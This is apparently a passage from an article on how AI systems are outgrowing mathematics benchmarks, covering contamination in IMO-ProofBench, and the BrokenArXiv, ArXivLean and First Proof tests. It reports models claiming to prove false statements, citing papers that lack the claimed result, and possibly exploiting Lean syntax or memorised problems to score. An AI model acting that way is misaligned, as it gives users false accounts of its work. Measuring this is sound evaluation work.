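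However, this can't explain the rise in scores on IMO-ProofBench. Its designers tested a model that had already trained on proofs, and the score still rose from 66% to 92% in three months. Better scaffolds and more compute must account for some of the later gains, as they did for Gemini in *Escaping the Cognitive Well*.

#### A large supply of old problems

Training on decades of past papers could help a model, either by letting it remember a particular solution or by teaching it the standard techniques.

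IMO-ProofBench makes it possible to look for the first effect, because some of its problems were new and others were public.

| System | New problems | Altered IMO 2024 | USAMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Heavy | 11.1% | 7.1% | 76.2% |
| o3 | 15.1% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5 | 15.9% | 33.3% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO gold version | 61.1% | 76.2% | 69.0% |

Grok 4 Heavy's results look suspicious. It did seven times as well on the one public paper that nobody had altered, and it's hard to think of an innocent reason for that. Luong and colleagues suggest overfitting. That paper has six problems, each worth about 17 points, so a difference on one problem can't explain the 65-point gap.

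In the other two rows, by contrast, GPT-5 did about as well on new problems as on the USAMO, and Google's model scored only 8 points lower. Memory therefore inflated some scores, but high scores did not require it.

Learning techniques from old problems is harder to rule out, and probably did matter. Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that in research mathematics, AI systems also did best on problems that resembled published results. Three systems solved Problem 2 of the group's second batch, all by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a related question.

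#### Short, self-contained solutions

*Riemann-Bench* (2026) argues that olympiads are a poor guide to research because they cover only algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and deliberately avoid advanced machinery such as calculus. Contestants also know that each problem has a solution somebody can find in an afternoon, which narrows the search a great deal.

If that were the main reason for the short lifetimes, tests based on research should have lasted much longer. First Proof hasn't, although its organisers also limit the length of the known proofs, to 8 pages in the second batch and 12 in the third. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model also solved an open problem in May 2026, disproving Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Nine mathematicians verified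 the argument. Nobody had known beforehand that a short solution existed, or whether the conjecture was true.

That is one success chosen from an unknown number of attempts, so we can't infer a success rate from it. But it makes it hard to argue that models can only solve olympiad-sized problems.

#### Laboratories aiming at a famous target

An IMO gold medal brings a company publicity, and several companies clearly worked towards one. Google built a suite of benchmarks as part of its effort. Models might have taken longer to beat a less famous test because nobody would have been working towards it.

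But scores rose on less famous tests too. MathArena estimates that the best model's average score across all its benchmarks rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later. The exact gain is uncertain because nobody runs old models on every new test, so MathArena fills in the missing results with a statistical model. GPT-5.5 also scored 74% on ArXivMath, which takes final-answer questions from new research papers and had not been the focus of years of public competition.

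The best evidence for this explanation is GPT-5.4's low score on a task that companies seem to have neglected. The model scored 95% on the 2026 USAMO but only 38% on a test of whether it would refuse to prove false statements.

### Replacing the contests

In response to saturation, MathArena's team now retires tests that no longer distinguish between models and adds new ones. Of the tests in the original 2025 paper, only Project Euler, a collection of problems that people usually solve by writing code, is still active.

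Using new contests avoids most contamination, but it doesn't make the problems harder. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT in 2026, and the team says the final-answer contests are now mainly useful for testing smaller models and new training methods. The proof contests still separate the leading models from the rest.

The other three responses change what the model has to do.

### BrokenArXiv and false statements

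An olympiad "prove that" problem always has a proof. A model can therefore assume the statement is true without losing points, but the same assumption is dangerous in research, where many plausible claims are false.

INSAIT's *BrokenMath* tested this with 504 false theorems based on contest problems. MathArena's BrokenArXiv uses 87 statements based on research papers released between February and April 2026. A language model changes a claim from a paper's abstract so that it must be false if the paper is right. For example, it might reverse an implication, turning the true statement "every multiple of 4 is even" into "every even number is a multiple of 4". A member of the team checks the changed statement, and then the tested model is asked to prove it.

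The model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't find a proof. It fails if it claims to have one. A language model marks the responses, which is easier than marking proofs because it only has to recognise the claim.

| Model | BrokenArXiv | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16.2% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.2% | 60.7% |
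| Kimi K2.6 | 13.7% | 51.2% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 9.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5% | 47.0% |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored almost the same on the USAMO but 34 points apart on this test, so it can distinguish between models that the olympiad no longer distinguishes. Davis and Marcus complained in 2025 that models never gave up, and this was still true of most models a year later.

A high score on BrokenArXiv doesn't prove mathematical ability, because a program that answered "I can't prove this" every time would get 100%. The score is informative only alongside a score from a test that requires the model to solve problems.

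### ArXivLean and formal proofs of new results

ArXivLean has 41 problems from papers released in March and April 2026. A language model translates a claim from a paper's abstract into Lean, and an expert checks the translation. The tested model can run Lean, search its libraries and save lemmas. A separate program checks that the final proof hasn't exploited Lean's syntax to change the meaning of the statement.

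In May 2026, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved 7 of the 41 problems (17%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6. *Beyond Benchmarks* points out that a single problem may need thousands of lines of Lean because nobody has yet formalized the mathematics it depends on. The test therefore measures what a general model can do with Lean on a reasonable budget, not whether it understands the result.

This is also a reason to expect sudden jumps. *MechGeo* (2026) gives an example from Lean-IMO-Bench, which includes 14 olympiad geometry problems stated in Lean. The best previous system had proved two, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had proved none. MechGeo, a system designed for geometry in Lean, proved 12. It also found counterexamples to the other two statements, which lacked necessary assumptions, and proved both after experts repaired them. AlphaGeometry had shown two and a half years earlier that AI could do olympiad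 geometry, so the low scores had come from missing tools.

With enough resources, AI systems can already formalize some research, so ArXivLean's 17% is not an upper limit for all systems. Liu reports that in August 2026 OpenAI published Lean proofs for results on ten open problems.

### First Proof and expert referees

First Proof began as an experiment by eleven mathematicians, who released ten lemmas from their unpublished research in February 2026 and the proofs a week later. According to The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), the mathematicians wrote that it was "not yet clear" how well AI systems could solve research questions without an expert's help. One of them, the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, said he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea.

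The best public models proved two of the ten problems in the team's own tests, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Companies did better with internal systems. Liu reports about five correct solutions from OpenAI's system and six from Aletheia that most assessors accepted. But there were no rules about human help and no formal grading.

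For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues accepted only systems that used public models and ran every system themselves. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written which proof, and each solution went to at least two referees. As in a mathematics journal, a solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

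Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reported in June that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, a scaffold from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University that lets ChatGPT consult Claude and Gemini when it is stuck, solved six or seven. The totals are ranges because some solutions were on the border between needing minor and major revisions.

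The referees found some of the work impressive. One system solved a problem about random differential equations by a route the human authors hadn't used. But no system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Many solutions covered the routine steps in great detail and the hardest one too briefly, sometimes citing a paper that didn't contain the claimed result. The USAMO proofs of early 2025 had very similar flaws.

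First Proof (2026) published the third batch's results on 14 October. This time it deducted marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank if they couldn't solve it.

| | Second batch, June 2026 | Third batch, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof allowed | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| OpenAI model alone | 4–5 of 10, $117 | 7 of 10, $36 |
| ProofCouncil | 6–7 of 10, $3,200 | 9 of 10, $1,888 |
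| System using an open-weight model | not tested | 0 of 10, about $2,000 |

The OpenAI model in the third batch was GPT-6 Astra, which ProofCouncil also used. Every problem was solved by at least one system, if citations and style are ignored. Each batch had ten new problems, so a gain of two could partly reflect an easier set, though the longer proofs make that less likely.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the open-weight model, scored zero on First Proof even though a Moonshot system had scored 42 in Das's unofficial IMO test that summer. That test may have used a different model, but First Proof can still distinguish between systems with similar olympiad scores.

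With scores at 9 out of 10, the test may not separate the best systems for much longer. The referees' other marks leave more room for improvement, since they judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) found that leading models still struggled with doctoral-level proofs, and that skill at writing proofs didn't reliably go with skill at checking them.

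All of these tests give the model a statement and ask for a proof. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding interesting conjectures and useful definitions at least as important as proving statements, but they say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether a model can do this.
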